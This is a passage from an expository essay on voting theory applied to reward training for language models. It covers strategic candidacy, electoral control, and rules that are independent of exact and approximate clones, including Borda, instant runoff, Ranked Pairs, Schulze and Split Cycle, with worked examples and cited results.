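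A rule can also choose by lottery. A random dictatorship draws one voter at random and elects that voter's favorite. In the opening example, A would win with probability 40 percent, B with 35 percent and C with 25 percent. If C withdrew, C's 25 percent would go to B, raising B's chance to 60 percent. C would rather win than see B win, so withdrawing would leave C worse off. *Candidate stability and probabilistic voting procedures* (Rodríguez-Álvarez, 2006) shows that if candidates don't vote, random dictatorships are the only unanimous lottery rules under which no candidate ever gains by leaving any slate. The drawback in this example is a 40 percent chance of electing A, whom 60 of the 100 voters rank last.

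Weakening the stability requirement widens the choice of rules slightly. According to an earlier abstract (Rodríguez-Álvarez, 2002), if stability is required only when all candidates stand, and there are at least four, the rule must act like a random dictatorship whenever one candidate withdraws, but not when all stand. Allowing joint winners widens the choice less. Eraslan and McLennan (2004), in *Strategic candidacy for multivalued voting procedures*, find that a strong form of candidate stability still leads to a serial dictatorship, in which one voter decides and others only break ties in that voter's ranking, in a fixed order.

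### Do the candidates settle down?

Even if a candidate wants to leave the full slate, a smaller slate may be an equilibrium, meaning that nobody on it gains by leaving and nobody off it gains by joining. In the opening example, the slate of A and B is an equilibrium under plurality. C prefers B to A and stays out because A would win again if C joined.

Lang and colleagues looked for rules that always have an equilibrium of this kind, called "pure" because no candidate decides at random. Their list includes some rules not yet introduced. Veto elects the candidate whom the fewest voters rank last. Plurality with runoff holds a second vote between the top two candidates. Maximin elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is the least bad. The top cycle is the smallest group in which every member beats everyone outside it. The uncovered set contains each candidate who, for every rival,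 either beats that rival or beats someone who does. A fixed priority order breaks ties and picks the winner from the top cycle or the uncovered set.

| Rule | Number of potential candidates for which a pure equilibrium always exists |
|---|---|
| Plurality, veto, plurality with runoff, instant runoff | 3 |
| Borda | up to 4 |
| Maximin, uncovered set | up to 4, with an odd number of voters |
| Top cycle | up to 6, with an odd number of voters |
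| Copeland | any number, with an odd number of voters |

With four candidates and an odd number of voters, the guarantee covers every rule that elects Condorcet winners, including Ranked Pairs and Schulze.

Lang and colleagues found many of the counterexamples by computer. One has 13 voters and four candidates, and uses plurality voting with ties broken alphabetically. Candidate A ranks the candidates A, B, C, D; B ranks them B, A, C, D; C ranks them C, D, A, B; and D ranks them D, A, B, C. Starting with all four standing, the candidates' decisions to withdraw or rejoin can cycle.

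| Standing | First places | Winner | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 3, 3, 2, 5 | D | B leaves, because B prefers A to D |
| A, C, D | 5, 3, 5 | A | C leaves, because C prefers D to A |
| A, D | 5, 8 | D | B joins and wins |
| A, B, D | 3, 5, 5 | B | D leaves, because D prefers A to B |
| A, B | 7, 6 | A | C joins and wins |
| A, B, C | 4, 4, 5 | C | D joins and wins, restoring the full slate |

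No voter changes their mind. Each of the other nine possible slates also gives some candidate a reason to join or leave.

Copeland avoids this problem. Let c be the winner when everyone stands, and suppose that only c and the candidates c beats now stand. c beats everyone else on this slate, so nobody's departure can unseat c. Any newcomer would beat c, but c still has every victory it had on the full slate, and no other candidate can have more victories than it had there. Nobody can therefore overtake c, and the tie-break that favored c on the full slate would favor c again. This slate is therefore an equilibrium with the same winner as the full slate.

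It is less certain that candidates would reach an equilibrium. Lang and colleagues report elections under Copeland's rule in which candidates who all start out standing and keep making their best individual move never reach one.

An equilibrium may also leave a popular candidate off the ballot. In an example from the 1998 draft, three voters rank four candidates CDAB, DABC and BCDA, so all three prefer D to A. C faces A, the winner faces B, and the winner of that vote faces D if D stands. Voters think ahead at each stage. If D stays out, A wins, because choosing C in the first vote would lead to B and a majority prefers A to B. If D stands, C wins, because only C can beat D in the last vote and a majority prefers C to D. If D prefers A to C, D will therefore stay out, even though every voter prefers D to the winner.

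### One owner, many entries

The candidates in these games act separately, but a policy in training produces a whole slate, and a company may enter several models on a leaderboard. Computer scientists study such situations as electoral control, a line of work that Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick began in 1992. *Anyone but Him* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2005) sets out the definitions. In control by adding candidates, a chair who knows everyone's preferences starts with a slate and a pool of extra candidates, and chooses which of them to add so that a particular candidate wins. In control by deleting candidates, the chair may remove up to a given number. The chair may instead want only to stop a particular candidate from winning.

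Under plurality, the chair can sometimes change the winner by adding or deleting candidates, but deciding whether this can succeed is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Under a rule that elects the Condorcet winner, or nobody if there is none, adding candidates can stop the current winner but can't make a loser win, because more rivals never help a candidate beat everyone. Deleting other candidates can make a loser win but can't stop the current winner.

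That protection against added candidates depends on the rule being able to elect nobody. Copeland always produces a winner, and a chair can exploit that by adding candidates. If A beats B in a two-way race, the chair can make B win by adding three candidates who all beat A, lose to B, and beat one another in a cycle. B then has three victories, the newcomers have two each, and A has one.

Computational difficulty is weak protection against strategic candidacy. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (2025) cites several experiments in which hard election problems were solved quickly on practical examples. Defeating a candidate can also be easier than electing one. *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules* (2025) reports that under Copeland, replacing candidates to elect a favorite is NP-complete, but replacing them to defeat someone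 is not hard.

Cechlárová and Schlotter study parties that each choose one nominee from several possible candidates, and show how to check quickly whether a candidate would win against every combination of rival nominees under Borda, maximin or Copeland. Useful decoys are especially easy to search for under Borda, because each opponent changes the gap between two candidates' scores by an amount that doesn't depend on the other opponents. Someone who wants B to overtake A in reward training can judge possible decoys one at a time. Adding an answer y helps B if more people prefer B to y than prefer A to y. The slightly worse copy B′ in the previous section helped B because 100 percent of people preferred B to B′, while 55 percent preferred A to B′.

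### What carries over to a generator

The impossibility still holds when one owner controls the candidates instead of each candidate acting separately. An owner who can remove any number of entries can remove a single losing one, so a rule that no owner could exploit would have to be free of spoilers. The rest of the proof still works because it doesn't require candidates to rank themselves first.

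Several other premises fit reward training reasonably well. The developers' wishes don't enter the annotators' votes, unless the developers use the policy itself as a judge. An answer that everyone ranks first also gets the highest Borda score. But the winner may depend on more than the current slate, as in the previous section, where training reused old comparisons. Because a trained policy is a probability distribution over answers, Rodríguez-Álvarez's result on lotteries fits better than the theorem about single winners. Standard RLHF is not a random dictatorship, so it isn't exempt from that result either.

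The full slate is a poor fit for this setting because the theorem's dictator decides when all potential candidates stand, or all but one, and no annotator will ever see nearly every possible answer. In principle, a rule could follow a dictator on those enormous slates and use plurality on every slate that occurs in practice. That rule would satisfy candidate stability but still have all of plurality's problems. A useful guarantee would also have to exclude spoilers on realistic slates, and the theorem would then apply to each such slate with three or more answers.

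The assumption that every candidate most wants to win no longer holds, and this weakens the exceptions. With the 100 voters from the opening example, Copeland elects B, who would never withdraw. But a generator that wants C to win can leave B out, and C then beats A by 60 votes to 40. Random dictatorship has a similar weakness. C alone would not give up a 25 percent chance of winning, but an owner of both B and C who wants B to win can raise B's chance from 35 to 60 percent by withdrawing C.

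An owner who doesn't care which of the two wins gains nothing from that withdrawal, because their combined chance is 60 percent either way. The AI companies modeled in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) are closer to this kind of owner, since each company benefits when any of its models tops a leaderboard.

Copeland's equilibrium doesn't protect against an owner either, because it only rules out gains from one candidate moving alone. Lang and colleagues prove that, for most common rules, some elections have no slate that is safe from a group of candidates who move together. The members of such a group must all prefer the new winner. A developer choosing among text answers doesn't need such agreement, because the answers have no stake in the result.

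Spoilers can change the result even if nobody is trying to influence it. In the previous section, A regained the lead from B when fresh sampling made B′ rare, just as if someone had withdrawn B′ to help A.

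## Exact copies: which rules ignore clones

The easiest candidate to add to a slate is a copy of one already there. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, recalls trying something similar at age 12. He was running for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle, so he nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

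Tideman defines clones as a set of two or more candidates, smaller than the whole slate, where no voter ranks an outsider between two of them or level with one of them. The definition uses only the voters' rankings, so clones can differ in ways that voters care about a great deal. Berker and colleagues point out that two extremists from opposite ends of politics are clones if every voter puts both at the bottom.

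A rule is independent of clones if removing one member of a set of clones never changes whether the winner comes from that set or whether any particular candidate outside it wins. Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*, present this as a weaker substitute for full consistency between slates, which majority cycles make impossible. The rule may still react to new candidates, but not to how many clones a candidate has.

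### Splitting votes and padding scores

Berker and colleagues use an election with 12 voters, in which A₁ and A₂ are clones.

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A₁, A₂, B, C |
| 2 | A₂, A₁, B, C |
| 4 | B, C, A₂, A₁ |
| 3 | C, A₂, A₁, B |

Under plurality, B wins with four first-place votes, because the five voters who like the A candidates best split three to two. If A₂ withdraws, A₁ gets all five and wins.

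Under Borda, adding a second A helps A. Without A₂, A₁ and B tie on 13 points, and C has 10. With A₂ in the race, A₂ wins with 22 points, and B and C have 17 each. Nine of A₂'s points come from the nine voters, out of 12, who prefer it to its clone A₁.

According to Tideman, Borda justified the rule by arguing that every candidate ranked below x should add equally to the estimate of x's merit. That makes some sense if the candidates are spread evenly from good to bad, but not if somebody can choose where to put them.

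The reward for copying has no limit. Suppose k of n voters prefer b to a, and we add copies of b that every voter ranks directly below b, all in the same order. Each copy gives b a point from each of the n voters, but gives a a point only from the n − k voters who rank a above b, so b gains k points on a with every copy. If even one voter prefers b to a, b eventually overtakes a, however far behind it starts. It also stays ahead of its copies, because every voter ranks it above them. If there are other rivals, b needs at least one voter per rival who prefers b to that rival.

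Suppose the original slate is only a and b, and k of n voters prefer b. If voters rank each copy of b just below b, then b wins under Borda once there are more than n/k − 2 copies. In an example from Berker and colleagues, a leads b by 62 votes to 38, but adding one copy of b makes b win by 138 points to 124. If only one voter in 100 prefers b, it takes 99 copies, and if no voter does, b can't win with any number of copies.

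This proof assumes that voters agree the copies are worse than the original, as everyone did with B′ in the reward-training example. If the copies are perfect duplicates and voters are evenly split between the versions, b wins only half its comparisons with them. As copies fill the slate, b's Borda score approaches one half, while each rival's score approaches its share of the vote against b. Borda then elects b or a duplicate only if b beats every rival head to head. Otherwise it elects the rival that beats b by the most. A generator can therefore promote an answer more effectively with slightly worse copies than with perfect ones, and an extra typo in each copy is enough to make it worse.

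Copeland doesn't ignore clones either. In the 12-voter election, A₁, B and C tie with one head-to-head victory each when A₂ is left out. Adding A₂ gives C a second victory, and A₂ beats both A₁ and B, so C and A₂ tie for first and B drops out of the tie. Taking a majority vote on each pair before training a reward model turns Borda into Copeland, so it doesn't make the model ignore clones.

### Why three rules pass

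Only two of the 13 existing rules that Tideman examined were independent of clones. One is instant runoff, and the other declares a tie whenever there is a cycle at the top.

In the 12-voter election, instant runoff first eliminates A₂, whose two ballots go to A₁. A₁ then has five votes, B four and C three. C is eliminated next, and its ballots also go to A₁, which beats B 8 to 4. Without A₂, the count would have started at five, four and three and ended the same way.

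The same thing happens with any set of clones. While several clones remain, when one is eliminated, its ballots pass to another, because no voter ranks an outsider between them. The outsiders' totals are therefore the same however many clones there are. An outsider eliminated at this stage has fewer votes than every other outsider and each individual clone, so it would also have been eliminated if one clone had held all the group's votes. Once only one clone is left, the count is the same as if no other clone had run.

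Ranked Pairs passes because clones all have the same margin against any outsider. Suppose its final ranking put some outsiders between two clones. The one with the largest margin for or against the clones is below one clone and above the other, so the ranking contradicts one of two equal majorities. Moving the misplaced clone next to the other would remove this contradiction and could create only smaller ones. Ranked Pairs never contradicts a larger majority to satisfy smaller ones, so it keeps the clones together and puts the whole group where a single clone would have been.

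That argument assumes that unrelated majorities are never exactly equal. Tideman suspected that the result held even with ties, but Zavist and Tideman found a counterexample with seven candidates and nine voters, in which ten of the majorities are tied. In it, one candidate can win only if a clone of another candidate is standing. Their fix uses one voter's ranking to order the tied majorities. Because that voter also ranks the clones next to each other, the tie-break can't separate them. The drawback is that this voter gets more power than the others.

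The Schulze method compares two candidates by the strongest chain of victories from each to the other. If a chain between two outsiders runs through several clones, it can run through just one of them without getting weaker, because all the clones have the same margins against outsiders. Adding a clone therefore never strengthens the strongest chain between two outsiders. For the same reason, all the clones have equally strong chains to any given outsider, and equally strong chains from it. So either all the clones match or beat every outsider, or none of them does. If they all do, at least one clone wins, because comparisons by strongest chain never form a cycle.

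Maximin elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. It ignores clones that come in pairs but not larger sets. In one of Tideman's examples, three clones each beat z by three votes but lose to one another by 5, 9 and 13, so maximin elects z even though z loses to every other candidate. Tideman thought such cases so unlikely that most electorates might reasonably prefer maximin for its simplicity, but that judgment is less safe when somebody can produce clones in bulk.

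### Which clone should win

Independence of clones does not determine which member of a set of clones wins. In the 12-voter election, instant runoff elects A₁ even though nine voters prefer A₂ to A₁. Those nine include all seven voters who rank B or C first, but instant runoff eliminates A₂ before counting their lower preferences.

In 1996, Gilbert Laffond, Jean Lainé and Jean-François Laslier proposed a stronger condition, composition consistency, which involves applying a rule in two steps. The first step divides the slate into sets of clones (a set may have just one member) and applies the rule with each set treated as a single candidate. The second applies it to the members of the winning set alone. A composition-consistent rule gives the same result in two steps as in one, for every such division. With the 12 voters, instant runoff in two steps elects the A group by 8 to 4 and then A₂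 over A₁ by 9 to 3. In a single step it elects A₁, so it is not composition-consistent.

Berker and colleagues prove that composition consistency implies independence of clones, and that most of the clone-independent rules they examined don't meet the stronger condition. Schulze violates composition consistency in an election with 15 voters, eight of whom prefer one clone to the other. It declares the two clones tied because chains through the other candidates have strength 3 in both directions, which outweighs the direct margin of 1. Ranked Pairs is composition-consistent if one fixed voter breaks ties. Declaring every candidate who wins under some voter's tie-break a joint winner treats voters equally and keeps independence of clones, but loses composition consistency. For rules that output a whole ranking, Berker and colleagues show that no rule treating all voters equally can be composition-consistent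 on every set of ballots.

Berker and colleagues offer a general repair for rules that only pick winners. It arranges the slate in a PQ-tree, a diagram whose leaves are the candidates and whose branching points are sets of clones. Starting at the root, the repaired rule treats each branch as one candidate, finds the winning branch, and repeats this within that branch until one candidate remains. At some branching points, every voter ranks the branches either in one fixed order or in its exact reverse, so a contest between the first two branches decides whether to follow the first branch or the last. Building the tree takes time proportional to the number of voters times the cube of the number of candidates.

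Repaired instant runoff elects A₂ in the 12-voter election. The repair also preserves equal treatment of voters, and if the original rule always elects a Condorcet winner, so does the repaired one. But the repair can destroy monotonicity, the guarantee that moving a winner up a ballot never makes it lose. Suppose one of the voters who rank B, C, A₂, A₁ moves A₂ above C. C now separates the two A candidates on that ballot, so they are no longer clones and the repair no longer applies. Ordinary instant runoff then elects A₁, so moving A₂ up has made it lose.

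Tideman objected in 1987 that rules of this type, which look for clones before counting, have "ragged edges", meaning that the result can jump when a set of candidates just stops meeting the definition of clones. Berker and colleagues answer that realistic changes of opinion would leave clone sets intact, since clones reflect real closeness between candidates. That may be true for a small committee, but among thousands of annotators, one careless ballot is enough to break up a set.

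### Safe to stand, and obviously safe

Berker and colleagues also interpret the two conditions as protections for candidates deciding whether to stand. A procedure is strategy-proof if honest behavior is a participant's best choice whatever the others do. Under a clone-independent rule, standing is such a choice for candidates who favor their closest clones.

A candidate may still need a complicated argument to see this. In 2017, the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter test, under which a choice is obviously best if its worst possible result is at least as good as the best possible result of the alternative. Standing fails this test for A₁ under instant runoff. If A₁ stands and B doesn't, C can win. If A₁ stays out, its clone A₂ might win, and A₁ prefers A₂ to C.

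With a composition-consistent rule, the organizers can use the PQ-tree and ask candidates whether they are standing only when the count reaches their branch. By the time they ask A₁ and A₂, the A group has already won. The worst outcome for A₁ if it stands is that A₂ wins, which is also its best outcome if it withdraws. The procedure works like an election between parties followed by a primary inside the winning party. It also lets a suspicious candidate check the organizers' promise that the winner will come from its smallest set of clones.

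The comparison with strategy-proofness holds for candidates who decide for themselves, but it covers only part of what an owner can do. An owner who is happy with any winner from a set of clones gains nothing by adding more of them. An owner who prefers A₁ to A₂ can leave A₂ off the slate, so that no rule can elect it.

### Spoilers that are not copies

Clones are rare in politics. In Florida in 2000, George W. Bush beat Al Gore by 537 votes while 97,488 people voted for Ralph Nader, but Gore and Nader were surely not clones, because some voters would have ranked Bush between them. Holliday and Pacuit (2020) look for protection that extends beyond clones in *Split Cycle*. They start with a simplified version of the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, which used instant runoff.

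| Percent of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 37 | Republican, Democrat, Progressive |
| 29 | Democrat, Progressive, Republican |
| 34 | Progressive, Democrat, Republican |

The Democrat is eliminated first and the Progressive wins. Without the Republican, the Democrat would have beaten the Progressive by 66 to 34. This doesn't violate independence of clones, because the Republican is nobody's clone. In this simplified example, the Democrat and the Progressive are clones of each other, and repaired instant runoff would elect the Democrat. But if even one voter ranked the Republican between them, the repair would no longer work.

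Suppose a would win without b, and a majority prefers a to b. Holliday and Pacuit call a rule immune to spoilers if at least one of the two always wins when b joins. Berker and colleagues also credit Holliday and Pacuit with a companion condition, immunity to stealers, which rules out b winning in place of a. Together the two conditions require that a winner who beats a newcomer head to head still wins after the newcomer joins, which Holliday and Pacuit call stability for winners.

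A newcomer who beats the old winner may still change the result, even in favor of a third candidate. Suppose a beats c by one vote, b beats a by a larger margin, and c beats b by an even larger margin. Without b, a wins. With b, Holliday and Pacuit think c should win, because c's only defeat is the narrowest of the three. They consider the strong form of candidate stability too demanding because it ignores how the newcomer does against the old winner.

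Split Cycle, the rule they propose, finds the victory with the smallest margin in each majority cycle, then discards all of these victories at once. Any candidate with no remaining defeat wins. In the 12-voter election, both A candidates beat B by 4, B beats C by 6, and C beats each A by 2. Split Cycle discards C's two victories, which leaves A₂ as the only undefeated candidate.

The winners under Ranked Pairs and Schulze are always among the Split Cycle winners, but Split Cycle declares more ties. Holliday and Pacuit argue that the other two rules often avoid ties by excluding candidates who deserve to be among the winners. In simulated elections with seven candidates, in more than half of the cases where Schulze named fewer winners than Split Cycle, it excluded someone who would have won without a particular rival and who beat that rival head to head. For Ranked Pairs, in simulations with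 six or seven candidates and random rankings, the figure was about 85 percent.

| Rule | Ignores clones | Composition-consistent | Immune to spoilers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | no | no | no |
| Borda | no | no | no |
| Instant runoff | yes | no | no |
| Copeland | no | no | yes |
| Maximin | only in pairs | no | yes |
| Ranked Pairs, one voter breaking ties | yes | yes | no |
| Schulze | yes | no | no |
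| Split Cycle | yes | no | yes |

Copeland and maximin are immune to spoilers but lack stability for winners, so they are vulnerable to stealers. Split Cycle resists both, but its protection doesn't cover newcomers who beat the old winner, and whoever controls the slate can exploit that exception. In the three-way cycle above, a sponsor of c who can produce b can turn c's narrow loss to a into a win. Holliday and Pacuit see b as a real candidate whose victories deserve to count, but that defense is weaker if the sponsor wrote b to help c win.

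### Should training ignore copies?

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) lists independence of clones among the voting-theory conditions that matter most for AI training. In its example, 52 percent of a group want to eat at a Chinese restaurant and 48 percent at an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, the majority splits evenly between them and the Indian restaurant wins under plurality. The paper notes that restaurants are seldom clones but a chatbot's answers to the same question often nearly are, and that Borda badly violates the condition.

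Procaccia and colleagues add that a second version of an answer reveals little more about what annotators want. They also point out that if the training method ignores duplicates, developers can keep adding comparisons to a dataset without checking each new answer against the old ones. Halpern and colleagues argue that the number of versions of an answer reflects how developers sampled and filtered the data as much as what people prefer.

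The argument against ignoring clones is that repetition can be evidence of what is typical. If a hundred people independently propose the same slogan, it is probably popular. When a model attempts an arithmetic problem many times, its most common answer is usually more likely to be correct than any single attempt. A rule that ignores clones discards this information.

When one model generates all the candidates, their frequencies reflect what the policy tends to write, not how many people proposed each idea. After the first round of training, those tendencies partly reflect what earlier rounds rewarded. The frequencies also depend on how many ways there are to phrase an idea. RLHF already takes account of how typical an answer is, because it builds on the starting policy's probabilities. An idea that makes up 30 percent of the starting policy's answers keeps that advantage even if the reward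 model ignores how many wordings it comes in. If copies also raise the idea's reward, the same frequency counts twice.

The objection is more convincing when developers want to know whether a new answer improves on the usual one. A Borda score against the model's own answers measures this. Removing duplicates would make the score less accurate for this purpose, because it should reflect how often the model gives each answer.

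## Near-copies: why the guarantees weaken when duplicates are inexact

A paraphrase is seldom an exact clone of the original answer. Among a thousand annotators, a few will usually rank some third answer between the two, perhaps because they dislike a joke in one version, and independence of clones then guarantees nothing. Some researchers use voters' rankings to measure how close two candidates are, while others compare the candidates' content.

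### Counting the voters who separate a pair

*Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) proposes two measures, based on rankings, of how far two candidates are from being exact clones. Two candidates are α-deletion clones if at most a share α of voters rank anyone between them, so deleting those voters would leave exact clones. They are β-swap clones if voters rank at most β candidates between them on average. Both measures are zero for exact clones.

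The measures can disagree, as when ten voters rank 100 candidates like this.

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 5 | a₂, a₁, a₃, …, a₁₀₀ |
| 4 | a₁, a₂, a₃, …, a₁₀₀ |
| 1 | a₁, a₃, a₁₀₀, …, a₂ |

Only the last voter separates a₁ from a₂, so α is 0.1 for that pair. But this voter puts 98 candidates between them, so β is 9.8. Four voters separate a₁ from a₃, each putting one candidate between them, so α and β are both 0.4. The closest partner of a₁ is therefore a₂ by deletions (α) and a₃ by swaps (β).

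Small elections make candidates look closer than they are. With m candidates, the average of α over all pairs is always (m − 2)/m, and the average of β is (m − 2)/3. With four candidates, half the voters rank the average pair side by side, regardless of how similar the candidates are.

### One ballot can be enough

Independence of clones, extended to near-clones, requires that if either member of a close pair leaves, candidates outside the pair win or lose as before, and the remaining member wins exactly when one of the pair won before. Delemazure proves that no rule that follows the majority when only two candidates are left can satisfy this for any α above zero. The proof uses 2k + 1 voters.

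| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| k | a, b, c |
| k | c, b, a |
| 1 | a, c, b |

Every voter ranks b and c side by side, so they are exact clones. Only the last voter separates a from b, so α for a and b is 1/(2k + 1), which we can make as small as we like by increasing k.

- If a wins, its near-clone b should win when a leaves. But c beats b by k + 1 votes to k.
- If b wins, its clone c should win when b leaves. But a beats c by k + 1 votes to k.
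- If c wins, b should win when c leaves. But a beats b by k + 1 votes to k.

The condition therefore fails whoever wins. With three candidates α and β are equal, so the proof covers both measures.

This condition is demanding. Here a beats both rivals, and electing a fails the condition only because b would not win if a left. Delemazure therefore also studies a weaker condition, which requires only that at least one of the two can leave without changing the outcome. A win by either candidate counts as the same outcome.

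With four or more candidates, instant runoff, Ranked Pairs and Schulze fail even this weaker condition, no matter how small α or β is. Delemazure's example for instant runoff looks like this with 405 voters.

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 100 | A, B, C, D |
| 100 | B, A, C, D |
| 100 | D, A, B, C |
| 101 | C, D, A, B |
| 2 | A, D, B, C |
| 2 | B, D, A, C |

Only the last four voters, about 1 percent, separate A from B. The count starts with 102 first places each for A and B, 101 for C and 100 for D. D goes out first, then C. Both candidates' ballots pass to A, which beats B 303 to 102.

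If either A or B withdraws, the other starts with 202 first places, D with 102 and C with 101. C goes out first, its ballots pass to D, and D wins by 203 to 202. So neither A nor B can win unless both stand. This is the reverse of vote splitting, and it gives someone who owns both a reason to enter both.

### The close contests behind the counterexamples

These examples all rely on near-ties. In the Ranked Pairs and Schulze example, A's margin over B grows with the number of voters, but every other margin stays at or below 12 votes.

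If a rule is independent of clones, its guarantee holds once we rewrite the ballots of the voters who separate a pair so that the two candidates are side by side. The guarantee can fail for the real ballots only if this rewriting changes the result, either with both candidates standing or with one of them missing. So if 1 percent of voters separate the pair, the guarantee can fail only in an election that 1 percent of voters could swing. The four voters above could swing theirs. If they had ranked A and B together, the one left standing would have started with 204 first places and D with 100, so D would have been eliminated before C.

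The theorems therefore show that for any degree of closeness, some electorate is affected, but an electorate with a clear result is safe once the copies are close enough. Suppose a share α of voters separate x from y. The other voters rank x and y on the same side of every outsider, so y's share of the vote against an outsider is at most α below x's. If α is 2 percent and x gets more than 52 percent against every outsider, y beats them all too. Any rule that elects Condorcet winners will then choose y if x leaves.

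This is less reassuring for a panel of five annotators, where each person casts a fifth of the votes. Near-ties may also be more common when whoever chooses the slate knows the voters' preferences, since they can look for candidates that produce near-ties.

One of Delemazure's more positive results is that, with three candidates and no tie for the win, instant runoff satisfies the weaker condition whenever at most a third of voters rank the outsider between the pair. If one of the pair is eliminated first, removing it from the election doesn't change the winner. If the outsider is eliminated first, at most a third of voters rank it first, and at most another third rank it between the pair. If we keep whichever of the pair more voters in that middle group prefer, that candidate gets at least half the vote against the outsider.

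With three candidates, Ranked Pairs and Schulze satisfy the weaker condition no matter how different the pair are, again if there is a single winner. If the number of voters is odd and the top cycle has at most three members, so does any rule that elects someone from the top cycle and ignores everyone outside it. Delemazure cites evidence that large elections usually have a Condorcet winner and that larger top cycles are uncommon. But since these results don't require the pair to be similar, they are more about removing losers than about near-clones. The weaker condition also offers little protection from a generator, which can withhold the candidate whose absence does change the result.

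### Scottish voters, skating judges and mini-juries

Delemazure looked for near-clones in three collections of real rankings. The first covers 1,070 local elections in Scotland, using only the ballots that ranked every candidate. None had exact clones. For the closest pair in each election, α averaged 0.24 and β averaged 0.44. Of the pairs with α at or below 0.2, 99.4 percent were two candidates from the same party.

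Exact clones were common in the smaller electorates. They appeared in 22 of 48 figure skating competitions, each with seven to nine judges. The third collection comes from 2,581 mini-juries, in which five people ranked four statements that a language model had written from the group's opinions. About 37 percent of the mini-juries had exact clones, compared with 17 percent for random rankings of the same size.

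The table shows the percentage of pairs that met the stronger condition, meaning that either candidate could be removed without changing the outcome. A pair is "near" if some voters, but no more than 20 percent, separate the two candidates.

| Rule | Mini-juries: exact clones | Mini-juries: near | Mini-juries: all pairs | Scotland: near | Scotland: all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 100 | 85 | 62 | 94 | 76 |
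| Ranked Pairs | 100 | 83 | 62 | 94 | 78 |
| Borda | 91 | 71 | 54 | 84 | 72 |
| Plurality | 91 | 73 | 48 | 84 | 66 |

In the skating data, all four rules passed for every near pair, because most competitions had a clear winner.

Rules that ignore exact clones still beat Borda and plurality by at least 10 points on near-clones, even without a guarantee. Their drop from 100 percent to about 84 percent in the mini-juries fits the argument about near-ties. With five voters, exactly one voter separates the candidates in a near-clone pair, and one ballot in five can often change the result. The mini-juries resemble reward training most closely because a model wrote every candidate, but nobody chose those statements to exploit the voting rule. A generator under optimization pressure could do more damage than these figures suggest.

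Delemazure leaves open whether any sensible rule can do better with four or more candidates, and suggests studying lotteries whose probabilities change only slightly when a near-clone is removed. Random dictatorship has this property. If x is removed, its first-place votes go to y, except those from voters who rank another candidate between them, so the other candidates' combined chance of winning rises by at most α. Halpern and colleagues note that maximal lotteries, which a later section covers, can shift even when the copies are arbitrarily close.

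### Comparing the answers themselves

We can identify near-clones from rankings only after people have voted, and in reward training an answer often appears in just one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues therefore judge similarity by content, measuring the distance between the answers' embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and similar texts usually get similar numbers.

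Under their definition, a training method is robust to approximate clones if, for every slate and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding an answer within ε of an existing answer x changes no existing score by more than δ and gives the new answer a score within δ of x's. The definition assumes the data contain the population's true win rates. Otherwise, a second version of x could be useful simply because it brings more votes.

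Standard reward fitting fails this test even at distance zero. In the proof by Procaccia and colleagues, a beats b 64 percent of the time, b beats c 64 percent of the time, and c beats a 55 percent of the time. With equal sampling, the Borda scores are 0.53 for a, 0.50 for b and 0.47 for c. Adding an exact duplicate of c changes the scores to 0.51, 0.53 and 0.48. The duplicate helps b, which usually beats c, and hurts a, which usually loses to it. The top answer changes from a to b, so at least one score must move by an amount that no choice of ε can reduce.

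Halpern and colleagues point out that developers can often merge exact duplicates before training. However, an exact-match filter misses copies that differ by a single adjective. Merging all answers within a fixed distance creates a new problem, because an answer just inside the cutoff adds nothing while one just outside counts in full.

Procaccia and colleagues instead give each answer x a weight w(x), the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to x than to any other answer on the slate. They then minimize

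L(r) = Σ w(x) · w(y) · p(x≻y) · log(1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y)))) + (λ/2) · Σ w(x) · r(x)²

The first sum is the loss from the section on reward training, with w in place of the sampling distribution q, and the second penalizes large scores. The fitted scores therefore still rank answers by Borda score, but against opponents weighted by w. The generator can no longer give an idea more influence by repeating it in the same words.

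For example, suppose the space of answers is a square with sides of length 1, and the slate has answers at three corners, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If we add a near-copy of the third answer at (0.9, 1), the copy gets a weight of about 0.395, and the original's weight falls to 0.025. The other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24.

### What the theorem needs

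Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones under several conditions. The space of answers must be bounded, λ must be positive, and the developers must know the win rate for every pair of answers. The reward model must be able to give each answer its own score. Each annotator's utilities for any two answers must differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the answers.

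The proof first shows that a close copy takes nearly all of its weight from the original. If the two had identical win rates, splitting the weight between them would not change the fitted scores. Their win rates do differ, but smoothness keeps the difference small, and with the penalty, a small change in the loss changes the scores only slightly.

How close a copy must be depends on the slate, and in the proof the requirement becomes stricter as the smallest weight shrinks. In the square, the first copy cut the original's weight to 0.025, so the proof gives a weaker guarantee for the next copy. The definition also covers only one addition at a time and sets no limit on the combined effect of a thousand copies.

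People can agree almost unanimously about a small flaw, a serious case that the smoothness condition rules out. In the earlier example, 55 of 100 people preferred A to B, and everyone preferred B to B′, a copy of B with a clumsy last sentence. If annotators' utilities changed smoothly and their choices followed the Bradley-Terry model, such a tiny edit would split them almost evenly between B and B′.

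In that case, weighting doesn't solve the problem. Suppose A has half the total weight, and B and B′ have a quarter each. B scores 0.60 and A scores 0.525, so B still wins because of B′, as it would whenever more than 70 percent of people preferred B to B′. Weighting limits the combined effect of many copies, but a single noticeably worse copy is enough to make B win here.

### Describing Paris

Procaccia and colleagues also compared the two methods on real text. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance, and then simulated three types of annotators.

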